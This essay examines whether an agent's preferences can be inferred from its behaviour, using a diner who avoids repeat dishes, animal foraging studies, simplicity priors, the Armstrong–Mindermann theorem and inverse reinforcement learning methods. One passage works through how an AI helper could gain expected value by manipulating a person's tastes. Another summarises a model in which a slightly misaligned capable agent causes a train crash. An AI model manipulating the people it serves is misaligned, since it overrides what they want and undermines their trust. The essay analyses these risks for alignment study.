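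John Broome's principle allows this repair only if it is rational to care whether a dish is a repeat. If a second A would bore the diner, it plausibly counts as a different outcome from the first. The answer is less clear if the diner would enjoy it just as much and refuses only because it is a repeat. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with a version of Broome's Maurice who would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about the mountains he had refused to climb. To tell whether this feeling changes the value of staying at home, we must first decide whether Maurice may rationally treat it as a relevant difference.

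Filipović argues that the proposed limits on redescription are either too permissive or unjustified, and suggests that we leave the outcomes as they are and accept that requirements such as transitivity don't apply everywhere. One could similarly say that the weak axiom applies to the choices the diner might make on a single day, but not to a week of meals. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't help an observer who has seen only the week of meals.

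A more useful fix is to include less of the history in the circumstances. If they include only the dishes the diner has had in the current round, every round starts in the same circumstances. Ordering A first in the first round and C first in the second would then be a contradiction. This approach assumes that nothing else about the past matters, and it requires the observer to know when a round begins.

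Advance orders provide another test, even within a single round. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out axioms for an agent whose preferences depend on a summary of the past, which a fixed rule updates after each choice. One axiom, dynamic consistency, applies to two plans that start with the same choice today. If the rest of the first plan will be at least as good as the rest of the second given the updated summary, whatever happens in between, the agent must rank the first plan at least as high today. A diner violates this if on Monday they strictly prefer "A today and A tomorrow" to "A today and B tomorrow", but on Tuesday, after having had A, they want B. A diner who knows and accepts their own no-repeat rule doesn't violate it, because on Monday they already plan to have B on Tuesday.

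### Why no reward in a single state forbids repeats

If the menu never changes, the restaurant has a single state, "four dishes on offer", and every order leads back to it. A Markov reward function then assigns one number to each dish, and no choice of these numbers can make avoiding repeats the only optimal behaviour.

To prove this, let $m$ be the largest of the four rewards and $\gamma$ the discount factor. No sequence of orders can be worth more than

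$$m + \gamma m + \gamma^2 m + \dots = \frac{m}{1-\gamma}$$

Ordering a dish worth $m$ every day achieves this total. A sequence without repeats achieves it only if every dish in the sequence is worth $m$, since a single worse dish lowers the sum. That leaves two cases:

- If every dish in the sequence is worth $m$, ordering one of them every day is equally good.
- If some dish in the sequence is worth less, ordering the best dish every day is strictly better.

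In both cases some repetitive behaviour is optimal. The argument covers both rules, and it also works for a single round of four meals if we replace the infinite sum with its first four terms. If every dish has a reward of zero, avoiding repeats is optimal, but so is every other behaviour. The Boltzmann rule doesn't help either, because Tuesday's probabilities are the same whatever the diner had on Monday. The chance of four different dishes in four meals is then at most 24/256, or about 9%.

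The general reason is that, for any Markov reward, some policy that depends only on the present state maximizes the expected total, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They contrast this with an agent that can collect one of two kinds of reward at each step and wants to maximize the smaller of the two totals. Its best choice may depend on what it has already collected, so there may be no Markov reward over the same states that captures its aim.

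Adding states may not solve the problem if the states leave out past choices. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider an agent with two states and two actions that must use each action in exactly one state. There are two ways to do this. Any Markov reward that makes both optimal makes each action optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is also optimal. Requiring repetition can be just as hard. Abel and colleagues show that on a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward makes "always move in the same direction" better than everything else.

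Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such reward, so the problem isn't limited to contrived cases.

### The cost of remembering used dishes

State augmentation removes the obstacle. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing states resolves the two-action counterexample. For the strict diner, the state has to include the set of dishes they have already had. The first A can then earn 4, the first B 3, the first C 2 and the first D 1, while repeats earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only optimal sequence for the first four meals is A, B, C, D, worth about 9.05. Having A twice before moving on would delay the other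 dishes and reduce the total to about 8.54. Once the diner has had all four dishes, every dish earns 0, so this reward doesn't determine Friday's choice.

The number of states depends on what the diner has to remember.

| What the state records | 4 dishes | 20 dishes |
|---|---|---|
| The last dish (weaker rule) | 5 | 21 |
| The last three dishes, in order (ban lasting three meals) | 41 | 7,241 |
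| The set of used dishes (strict rule) | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| The used dishes, in order | 65 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Each dish is either used or unused, so with $n$ dishes there are $2^n$ possible sets of used dishes. The weaker rule needs only one state for each possible last dish and one for the first meal. The bottom row shows how many fewer states the strict diner needs because order doesn't matter.

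An observer who knows the rule doesn't have to learn a separate value for every state, because the ranking of the dishes determines what the diner does in all of them. The large numbers matter to an observer who suspects that past choices affect present ones but doesn't know how. With 20 dishes, this observer faces almost 21 million combinations of a state and a dish. For the same reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. The diner's behaviour also covers very few of the states. In every run, the strict diner passes through the same five of the sixteen sets, from the empty one to the full one. To find out what the diner orders after having had only D, the restaurant has to serve D first.

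### Other reasons for the same record

A diner who would happily eat A every day may still order A, B, C and D in turn. The diner may be trying unfamiliar dishes, the kitchen may have only one portion of each, or the restaurant may make customers wait before reordering a dish. Similarly, thirsty mice that can get water from a spout only once every 90 seconds have a reason to go elsewhere after drinking. Distinguishing each explanation from a no-repeat preference takes a different change to the situation.

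| Possible reason | What to change | Diner's orders if this was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Wait until the diner knows all four dishes well | A every day |
| Depleted supply | Restock every dish overnight and tell the diner | A every day |
| Imposed waiting time | Lift the restriction and tell the diner | A every day |

A diner with a strict no-repeat preference still orders four different dishes in the next round after any of these changes. Free samples would be a poor way to make the dishes familiar, because the diner might count tasting a sample as having had the dish.

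An animal may avoid returning to a place because it has depleted the food there, which can look like a taste for variety. In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, birds left a feeding platform sooner the more often they had already visited it, but the food on the platforms was also running down. Rats in a radial maze have a similar reason not to return to an arm they have emptied. To test this explanation, Fitzgerald and colleagues let 15 rats explore a six-arm maze with food and 15 others explore it without food. They found no difference in how many repeat visits the rats made before entering every arm. The result was the same in a second experiment with hungrier rats, kept at 80% of their normal weight. The researchers conclude that rats spontaneously avoid places they have recently visited.

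*The role of exploration in win-shift and win-stay performance* found further evidence against depletion. Rats were more likely to switch arms when the first had been empty than when it had contained a reward. If they were avoiding arms whose food they had just eaten, we would expect them to switch more often after a reward.

Removing the food doesn't show whether the rats were exploring or avoiding repetition, because both lead them through every arm. Sanderson and Bannerman (2010), in *The role of habituation in hippocampus-dependent spatial working memory tasks*, propose a simpler mechanism, in which a place attracts less attention for a while after an animal has seen it. This mechanism involves no rule or mental list of where the animal has been, and it allows the animal to keep alternating between places it knows well. An animal that was only gathering information would have no reason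 to do that.

Sanderson and Bannerman also describe an experiment in which a restriction hid a difference between two groups of mice. Normal mice and mice without GluA1, a receptor component involved in short-term memory, searched a six-arm maze in which three arms held food. During training, a door closed off each arm once a mouse had left it, so neither group could repeat a visit. When the researchers later left the doors open, the normal mice still made very few repeat visits, but the mice without GluA1 made significantly more. The two groups were equally good at telling which arms held food.

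A repeat doesn't prove that an animal or a diner is willing to repeat, since they may have forgotten the earlier choice. Sanderson and Bannerman report that when normal mice returned to an arm in a similar maze, they more often chose one they had entered early in the run. A forgetful diner with a strict rule against repeats might likewise reorder Monday's dish before Wednesday's, which would look like a ban that expires. The restaurant could test for forgetting by giving the diner a list of their past orders.

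It may also matter whether the diner chose the earlier dish. To test this, the restaurant could serve A on Monday without asking. If the diner then orders A on Tuesday and something else on Wednesday, they object to choosing a dish twice, not to eating it twice. *Identifying signals of memory from observations of animal movements* describes an experiment that also took away the initial choice. Birds may return to places where they have stored food because they remember the place or simply because they like that kind of place. Balda and Kamil made Clark's nutcrackers store food in places the birds didn't favour, and the birds still went back to them.

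Even a well-tested refusal to repeat a choice may not carry over to other settings. Someone who never orders the same dish twice may be happy to sit at the same table every day. Reed (2016), in *Win-stay and win-shift lever-press strategies in an appetitively reinforced task for rats*, trained four groups of twelve rats to choose between two levers, with a different rule for each group. The group that had to switch levers after a reward took longer to learn its rule than any of the others, although rats readily switch after a reward in mazes. An observer who had seen rats only in mazes would have expected the opposite.

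Some observers would treat even a refusal that survives all these tests as a defect in the diner's planning instead of a preference.

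## Why the simplest explanation does not settle what an agent prefers

Two observers may agree about everything the diner does and still disagree about whether the refusal to repeat a dish is a preference or a defect. Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, does little by itself to settle this, because explanations that attribute completely different wants to the diner can be almost equally simple. It does help a great deal in predicting what the diner will order.

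### What simplicity achieves

To apply the razor mathematically, an observer needs a measure of simplicity. A common choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of complexity $L$ an initial weight of $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose the diner always orders the best dish they haven't yet had in the current round, and starts a new round after having all four. There are 24 possible rankings, so specifying one takes about 5 bits, and a short program can turn it into an order for every history. An arbitrary table for the first week needs two bits for each of its 5,461 entries, or 10,922 bits in total. If the program and the ranking together take 200 bits, the rule starts with more than $2^{10{,}700}$ times the weight of a typical table.

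This overstates the rule's advantage, because a huge number of tables fit whatever the diner orders. With equal weights, the tables together give any particular week of orders a probability of 1 in 16,384. The rule with an unknown ranking gives the orders A, B, C, D, A, B, C a probability of 1 in 24. That week of orders is about 680 times more probable under the rule, and each further meal that follows the rule multiplies this ratio by four. If "the diner follows this rule" takes 50 bits more to state than "the diner follows some table or other", the rule becomes the likelier explanation after 28 meals, though it would never become so for an observer with a uniform prior over tables.

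*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a guarantee for an observer who considers every computable rule and weights each by its length. Over any number of predictions, this observer's total surprise in bits exceeds that of someone who knew the true rule by at most the rule's length. So if a diner follows a 200-bit rule, the observer will have at most 200 more bits of surprise over a lifetime of meals than someone who knew the rule.

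Philosophers still dispute why anyone should favour simple hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the practice as a pragmatic basis for learning algorithms, against an argument that learning theory equally supports favouring complex hypotheses. But even an observer who fully accepts Occam's razor has difficulty moving from predicting what an agent will do to inferring what it wants.

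### Compression as a test for goals

Simplicity does help us decide whether to attribute preferences to a system at all. Some reward function always fits the behaviour, so finding one isn't enough. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), proposes asking instead whether a utility function makes the behaviour easier to predict.

Fernandez compares two programs that predict a robot that only twitches. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the one that a utility function ranks highest. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot doesn't seem goal-directed. But it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez distinguishes saving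 effort in this way from shortening the description. The length of the shortest description depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant.

Rohin Shah, whose argument about twitching robots Fernandez was answering, replied that if the test is meant to identify dangerous systems, it also picks out harmless ones. Many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't fear a laptop takeover. This is a good objection to using the test to measure danger, but not to using it to judge when talk of goals is informative.

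Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett use a similar test for whether a system has beliefs and desires at all. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they attribute beliefs and desires to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This condition is meant to keep thermometers from being counted as having beliefs.

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They considered a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" selects each move from a 24-entry table, based on its last move and what is in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional wrong moves. The observer starts with 50% credence in each kind of explanation and applies Bayes's rule. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability each explanation assigns to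 the triangle's path, so a lower score means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 makes the agent explanation more than 900 times as likely. A slow route still counts as pursuing a goal, because few random paths would have reached the balloon.

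In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device scored 64.5 and an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, so an observer who considered only fixed goals would have concluded that the triangle had no goal. An agent that could switch goals scored 30.3.

The results also depend on which goals the observer considers. "Following the walls" could be a goal, but the observer's list contained only the four balloons. The observer also assumed that every agent in the comparison took a shortest route to its goal, with some errors. Without this assumption, the observer could not infer a goal from the path, because a triangle that goes straight to the red balloon might be trying to avoid it and planning extremely badly.

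### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know the agent's planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning that an agent with both would behave exactly as observed.

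The observer is assumed to know the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The state can contain the entire history, so this covers agents whose preferences depend on the past. More observation can't help, since the observer can already predict what the agent would do in any situation.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is to choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. For example, the diner's orders can't refute the claim that the diner cares only about D, because the diner may have a planner that orders A, B, C and D in turn regardless of what they want. Similarly, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward makes the two compatible. So behaviour can rule out only planners that could never produce it.

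The practical cost is clearest for a helper who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The benchmark for the helper's regret is the best possible result under the agent's true reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$$

Here $\pi$ is the helper's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

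Suppose the helper must serve one of two dishes, with rewards between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to serve a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a regret of 2. Always serving dish A risks that full regret, while tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1. With four dishes, choosing each with equal probability can still give an expected regret of 1.5. A helper can expect to do better if it has good reason to think these worst cases are unlikely, but behaviour alone can't provide that reason, because it is compatible with every reward.

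### Why the wrong pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a simplicity prior is not enough to rule out this result, although one usually rules out similar results. They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy and can be built directly from it.

| Reward | Planner | What it would mean for the diner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | The diner wants nothing and orders this way anyway |
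| 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for the rest | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | The diner wants, for its own sake, to place exactly these orders |
| −1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for the rest | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The diner hates every order and always picks the worst option |

The degenerate pairs are short because we can produce each one by adding a few lines to the shortest program for any compatible pair. Some of these lines apply the compatible pair's planner to its reward, which gives the observed policy. The rest turn that policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by returning 1 if an action is the one the policy takes and 0 otherwise. The added lines are the same length whatever compatible pair we start with. If the shortest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits and the additions take 30, none of the degenerate pairs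 takes more than 1,030.

Another pair comes from reversing both parts. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so $(-p,-R)$ is compatible whenever $(p,R)$ is, and stating it takes only two extra minus signs. A diner who likes A best and always picks the best dish not yet used in the round has a reversed counterpart, who likes D best and always picks the worst one. The two place identical orders.

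The definitions imply that all these pairs are compatible, but how short they are depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of someone's wants and every other account takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language $c$-reasonable if converting a pair into a degenerate one, or reversing it, never adds more than $c$ bits. They prove that, in such a language, the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the shortest compatible pair, and a pair and its reverse are within $c$ bits of each other. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages can express all of these operations briefly.

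Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. If the measure also counts running time, the planner that ignores the reward still counts as simple, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. With suitable technical changes, the other two degenerate pairs also count as simple. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the simple planners in the table. If the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, a mixture of degenerate pairs can qualify, such as one pair for some states and another for the rest.

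### Whether the sensible account is longer

The proofs do not show whether the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes, is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. This matters because even a constant difference in length can greatly change the probabilities under a simplicity prior. If the sensible pair were 30 bits shorter than a degenerate one, the prior would favour it by about a billion to one.

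Several arguments have been offered for the conjecture. One is that people's biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's rationality has to specify how large such effects are. It also has to specify which patterns are mistakes, which a record of the person's actions does not show. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer what people want from what they do.

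Critics point out that a complicated account may still be the shortest one. The behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so the degenerate pairs have to reproduce all that complexity too. A description that contains more information also isn't necessarily longer. The shortest program for the first million digits of pi specifies a particular formula for pi, which the digits don't contain. Few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics just because physicists are still searching for the laws of nature.

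These objections seem strong enough to leave the conjecture open. But they don't show that simplicity can decide between a pair and its reverse, which may differ in complexity by only a few bits. In physics, two minus signs that cancel would do no harm, because a physicist mostly cares about the predictions. But a helper acts on the reward without the planner, so if it infers the reversed pair, it will do the opposite of what the agent wants.

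### An agent with three buttons

Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* uses an agent called H, whose program is completely known, to illustrate the problem. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and starts by pressing B(0) every turn. An outsider can press a third button, X, which makes H switch from B(0) to B(1) or back. H shuts off after a fixed number of turns.

Suppose there are ten turns and the outsider presses X after the fourth. H presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times. Armstrong considers three natural rewards.

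| What H wants | What X does to H | H's score | Best use of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(0): to press B(0) | Overrides it, like coercive brain surgery | 4 out of 10 | Never press it |
| R(1): to press B(1) | Frees it, as from an annoying social obligation | 6 out of 10 | Press it before the first turn |
| R(2): to press whichever button it is currently set to press | Changes what it enjoys | 10 out of 10 | It makes no difference |

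Reading H's program more carefully won't settle which row is right, because the program contains nothing except the switching.

One reader of the essay objected that H has no wants to discover. A ballpoint pen leaves marks until someone retracts the tip, and nobody asks what the pen prefers. This seems right about H, which would probably fail Fernandez's test too. Armstrong replied that many human values behave like H when people haven't examined them much, since they shift with influences that the person isn't sure are relevant. The point also applies to systems that most people would say have goals. If a chess program tries unusually hard to keep its bishops, it may want to keep them, or it may want to win and overestimate their value.

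The reading on which H is always rational counts any manipulation as a success, so it is not a safe default. If an advertiser tricks the diner into craving bread, then on this reading the diner who orders bread is getting exactly what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper can have a reason to manipulate even when it gives this reading very little credence. Suppose the diner's present orders are worth 0.5 a day. The helper could change the diner's tastes so that their orders are worth 0.499 by the old tastes and 1 by the new ones. If the helper has 1% credence that the new tastes are the ones that count, it expects 0.99 × 0.499 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.504, from making the change, slightly more than the 0.5 from leaving the diner alone.

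### A taste for variety or a defect

The diner's refusal to repeat dishes raises the same problem in a less artificial form. Suppose again that the diner works through A, B, C and D in that order, round after round, and consider two explanations:

- The diner wants variety. In each round, first helpings of A, B, C and D are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and repeats are worth nothing. The planner picks the most valuable dish.
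- The diner wants A every day. The dishes are always worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, including repeats. But the planner has a defect that stops the diner from choosing any dish already used in the round, so they settle for the best of the others.

Both explanations predict the same order after every history. They are also about equally long, since each contains a ranking, a list of used dishes and an instruction to avoid the dishes on the list. They differ in whether that instruction is part of the reward or the planner.

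Now suppose a helper can choose the diner's next four meals. The table gives the total value of each plan.

| Helper's plan | If the diner wants variety | If the diner has the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Serve A, B, C, D | 10 | 10 |
| Serve A every day | 4 | 16 |

If the diner wants variety, the helper should leave the orders as they are, or perhaps look for a restaurant with more dishes. If the diner has the defect, the helper should serve A every day, whatever the diner orders. With these numbers, serving A every day has the higher expected value if the helper thinks the defect is more likely than not. But that threshold depends on how the units of the two rewards compare. If we double all the values for the variety-seeker, the diner's behaviour stays the same, but the helper's credence in the defect must now be above two-thirds for serving A every day to have the higher expected value.

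If we assume, as might seem reasonable, that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random, the defect becomes less likely. If the diner has the defect, random orders would be worth an average of 10 over four days, exactly what the diner gets now. If the diner is a variety-seeker, random orders would be worth only about 6.8 over the first round, so the diner's actual orders are better than chance. But the assumption doesn't help much with a milder defect that only blocks the same dish twice in a row. A diner with that defect orders A, B, A, B, which is worth 14 if repeats are as good as the first time. This is also better than chance, so the helper could still think that the diner would be happier with A every day.

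Asking the diner would not settle the matter by itself, because speech is also behaviour and the known policy already includes everything the diner would say. A diner who says "I'd love A again but can't bring myself to order it" seems to have the defect, but this answer is evidence for the defect only if the helper assumes that the diner's words are a better guide to their wants than their orders are.

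### Why people agree about what others want

Most people don't find these problems very hard. They would probably guess that the diner likes variety, and the diner would probably confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. Their theorems also apply to human observers, so they conclude that people share assumptions beyond simplicity that were not learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

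This explains the agreement but does not show that the judgements are correct, and the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paradox is a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the independence condition.

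Predictive success does not by itself show that our judgements are roughly right, because all compatible pairs yield the same predictions. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes Dennett's practice of treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it from treating it as having preferences in order to satisfy them. Good predictions support an assumption about wants only if the people who make them are right about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

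Other critics compare wants to the files on a computer. A complete physical description of the machine contains no files until someone specifies how to read its states, yet computers do have files. The comparison rightly shows that needing an interpretation doesn't make something unreal. But a computer's designers chose how to read its disk and can tell us, while people have no designer to ask. Observers who interpret the same person's behaviour differently may give a helper opposite instructions.

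A few obvious assumptions might be enough to settle what an agent prefers, but nobody in a discussion of the essay gave a set precise enough to do so. One reader described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. A reversed reward implies that this reader wanted to stab themselves instead, so a single example seems sufficient to reject it. Armstrong agreed that such examples exclude many rewards, including the degenerate ones in the essay, but thought that too many bad ones would remain. Other readers suggested requiring a simple reward and a planner that is good at achieving it. One of them noticed that this tends to pick out simple side effects of what people do, such as increasing disorder in the universe.

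### Charity and naturalness

Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, called radical interpretation, since the 1970s. Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis allowed the interpreter to know all the physical facts about the person, including what happens in their brain.

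Even knowing how an agent's program works may not be enough to tell what the agent prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds two kings in a game of poker and has a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat her only with the last two tens, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, given his confidence, that he will probably win. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she appears to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she appears to want to lose. But these inferences hold only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

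Lewis made a more general argument in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He describes a person by a probability function over possible worlds, which represents their beliefs, and a value function over the same worlds. Two worlds can be alike in everything a diner ever perceives or does, but differ in whether the restaurant's cooks go home happy or suffer. Swapping the probabilities and values of these two worlds changes none of the diner's predicted behaviour. So if an interpretation on which the diner wants the cooks to be happy fits the behaviour, so does one on which the diner wants them to suffer.

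Lewis concludes that interpreters need further constraints. One is charity, which favours attitudes we would consider reasonable for someone who has lived the person's life. Another is a preference for natural properties, roughly those whose instances really resemble one another. We should attribute a belief that emeralds are green before a belief that they are "grue", which applies to green things observed so far and to blue things not yet observed. Similarly, we should attribute a desire to live long before a desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

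Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters to Lewis here only because it helps determine what is rational. People need less evidence to reasonably believe that all emeralds are green than that all emeralds are grue, so a charitable interpreter attributes the belief about green to them.

Charity and naturalness exclude different bad accounts of the diner. Charity counts against the reversed diner, who longs for D and always picks the worst dish available. But if charity meant only not attributing mistakes to the diner, it could allow a reward of 1 for every order the diner places, since a diner with that reward never makes a mistake. Naturalness counts against this reward when the orders have nothing in common except that the diner places them. Neither constraint clearly settles the dispute about variety, because wanting variety and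 wanting a favourite dish every day are both natural and reasonable. Charity perhaps favours variety slightly, since that account involves no defect, but an observer who has met people with compulsions might give this little weight.

These constraints could also lead an observer to wrongly explain away an arbitrary lookup-table preference as a series of mistakes, because such a preference is unnatural by Lewis's standards. Lewis allows for exceptions. He discusses "quaddition", which is the same as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number is above some limit. By default we should take someone who calculates to be adding, but a person could decide to start quadding tomorrow to tease philosophers. They would have to say or think something that fits badly with ordinary addition. A diner who follows a strange table would likewise need to provide evidence that doesn't fit a more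 natural interpretation.

### Whether such assumptions are legitimate

Lewis agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour must be supplemented with constraints on how to interpret it, but they understand those constraints differently. For Lewis, part of having a desire is that the best interpretation attributes it to the agent, so the constraints aren't a guess about human psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann describe theirs as beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They connect their result to Hume's argument that what ought to be never follows from what is without a further premise.

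On Lewis's view, the constraints are legitimate because they are part of what a desire is, but an interpreter still has to apply them. An interpreter who finds it unreasonable to refuse a favourite dish will attribute a defect to the diner, while one who finds it reasonable won't. If they still disagree after learning all the facts, the principle of charity doesn't determine whose standard to use.

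*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a similar objection to systems that learn values from human choices. A person who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, conforming to others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence the system. A common reply is to assume that people have a utility function and estimate it from the data. The paper argues that this assumption is a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice. That seems right, but it is more a reason to state such assumptions openly than to avoid them, because without any assumptions the data would support no conclusion about values.

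Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone, and ask how much harm an imperfect account of someone's values can do. They model a powerful agent whose values differ from people's in only a small share of possible outcomes. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash. As the agent becomes better at getting what it values, a crash becomes nearly certain.

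They prove that in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, a single wrong value is enough to make such a disaster possible. This doesn't mean that a disaster is likely, since only errors in certain places cause one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a different error. In its main example, a system can end up severely misaligned if it even slightly confuses what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else.

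Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard a system pursues its goal. For the diner's helper, the cautious choice is to leave the orders alone, which is worth 10 whether the diner wants variety or has the defect. But this choice isn't neutral, because a diner with the defect misses out on the 16 they would have got from A every day.

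## Algorithms that infer changing and history-dependent preferences

A helper that does more than leave the diner's orders alone needs an estimate of what the diner wants. Several algorithms can produce one even when preferences change or depend on past choices. They assume a planner, usually the Boltzmann rule, so they don't separate wants from mistakes, but they weaken the assumption of one stable reward. Some let the agent switch between a few reward functions, and others let the past affect the agent only through a small number of memory states.

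### Mice in a labyrinth

Much of this research uses data that Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. They let mice explore a dark labyrinth freely for seven hours. Its 127 nodes were laid out like a tree that forks at each junction. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and a port at one end node gave them water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice were not thirsty and had no water port.

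The thirsty mice ran to the port, drank, wandered off and sometimes returned to the entrance. If a mouse at a given junction turns towards the port at one time and away from it at another, a single reward function that depends only on the mouse's location can explain the difference only as random error.

### Rewards that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift over time. Their method, dynamic IRL, assumes that the mouse has a few goal maps, each of which assigns a reward to every node. The reward for node $s$ at time $t$ is a weighted sum of the maps:

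$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Here $u_k(s)$ is the reward for node $s$ on map $k$, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight of that map at time $t$. If the weight of a "water" map falls while that of a "home" map rises, the mouse gradually loses interest in the port.

Without the maps, an observer would have to learn a separate reward for every place at every time step. In one of Ashwood and colleagues' simulations, with 25 places and 50 time steps, that would be 1,250 numbers. With two maps and their weights, the observer has to learn only (25 + 50) × 2 = 150. The method also assumes that each weight changes little from one step to the next.

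The algorithm starts with random maps and weights. It adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, then adjusts the weights, and keeps alternating. For the thirsty mice it found a water map and a home map. Some ambiguity remains even if all the assumptions hold, because doubling a map and halving its weights leaves the reward unchanged.

The weights depend on the time since the start of a run and are the same for every run, so preferences have to change in a similar way during each run. Suppose the diner loses interest in A on Wednesday one week and on Saturday the next. Dynamic IRL would merge the two weeks into one slow decline in interest that didn't happen in either.

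### Switching between a few rewards

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, instead assume that preferences change abruptly. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), exactly one of $K$ reward functions, which they call intentions, is active at any time. The observer can't see which intention is active, and the probability that each intention is active at the next step depends only on the current one.

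Suppose the diner orders A from Monday to Friday and B at weekends. HIQL would correctly find one intention for each dish. Because one weekday in five comes just before a weekend, it would estimate a 20% chance of switching to B after every weekday. The true chance is zero after each day from Monday to Thursday and 100% after Friday. Under HIQL's estimate, a run of exactly five As has a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8%. HIQL couldn't predict when the diner would switch because its model doesn't record how long an intention has lasted.

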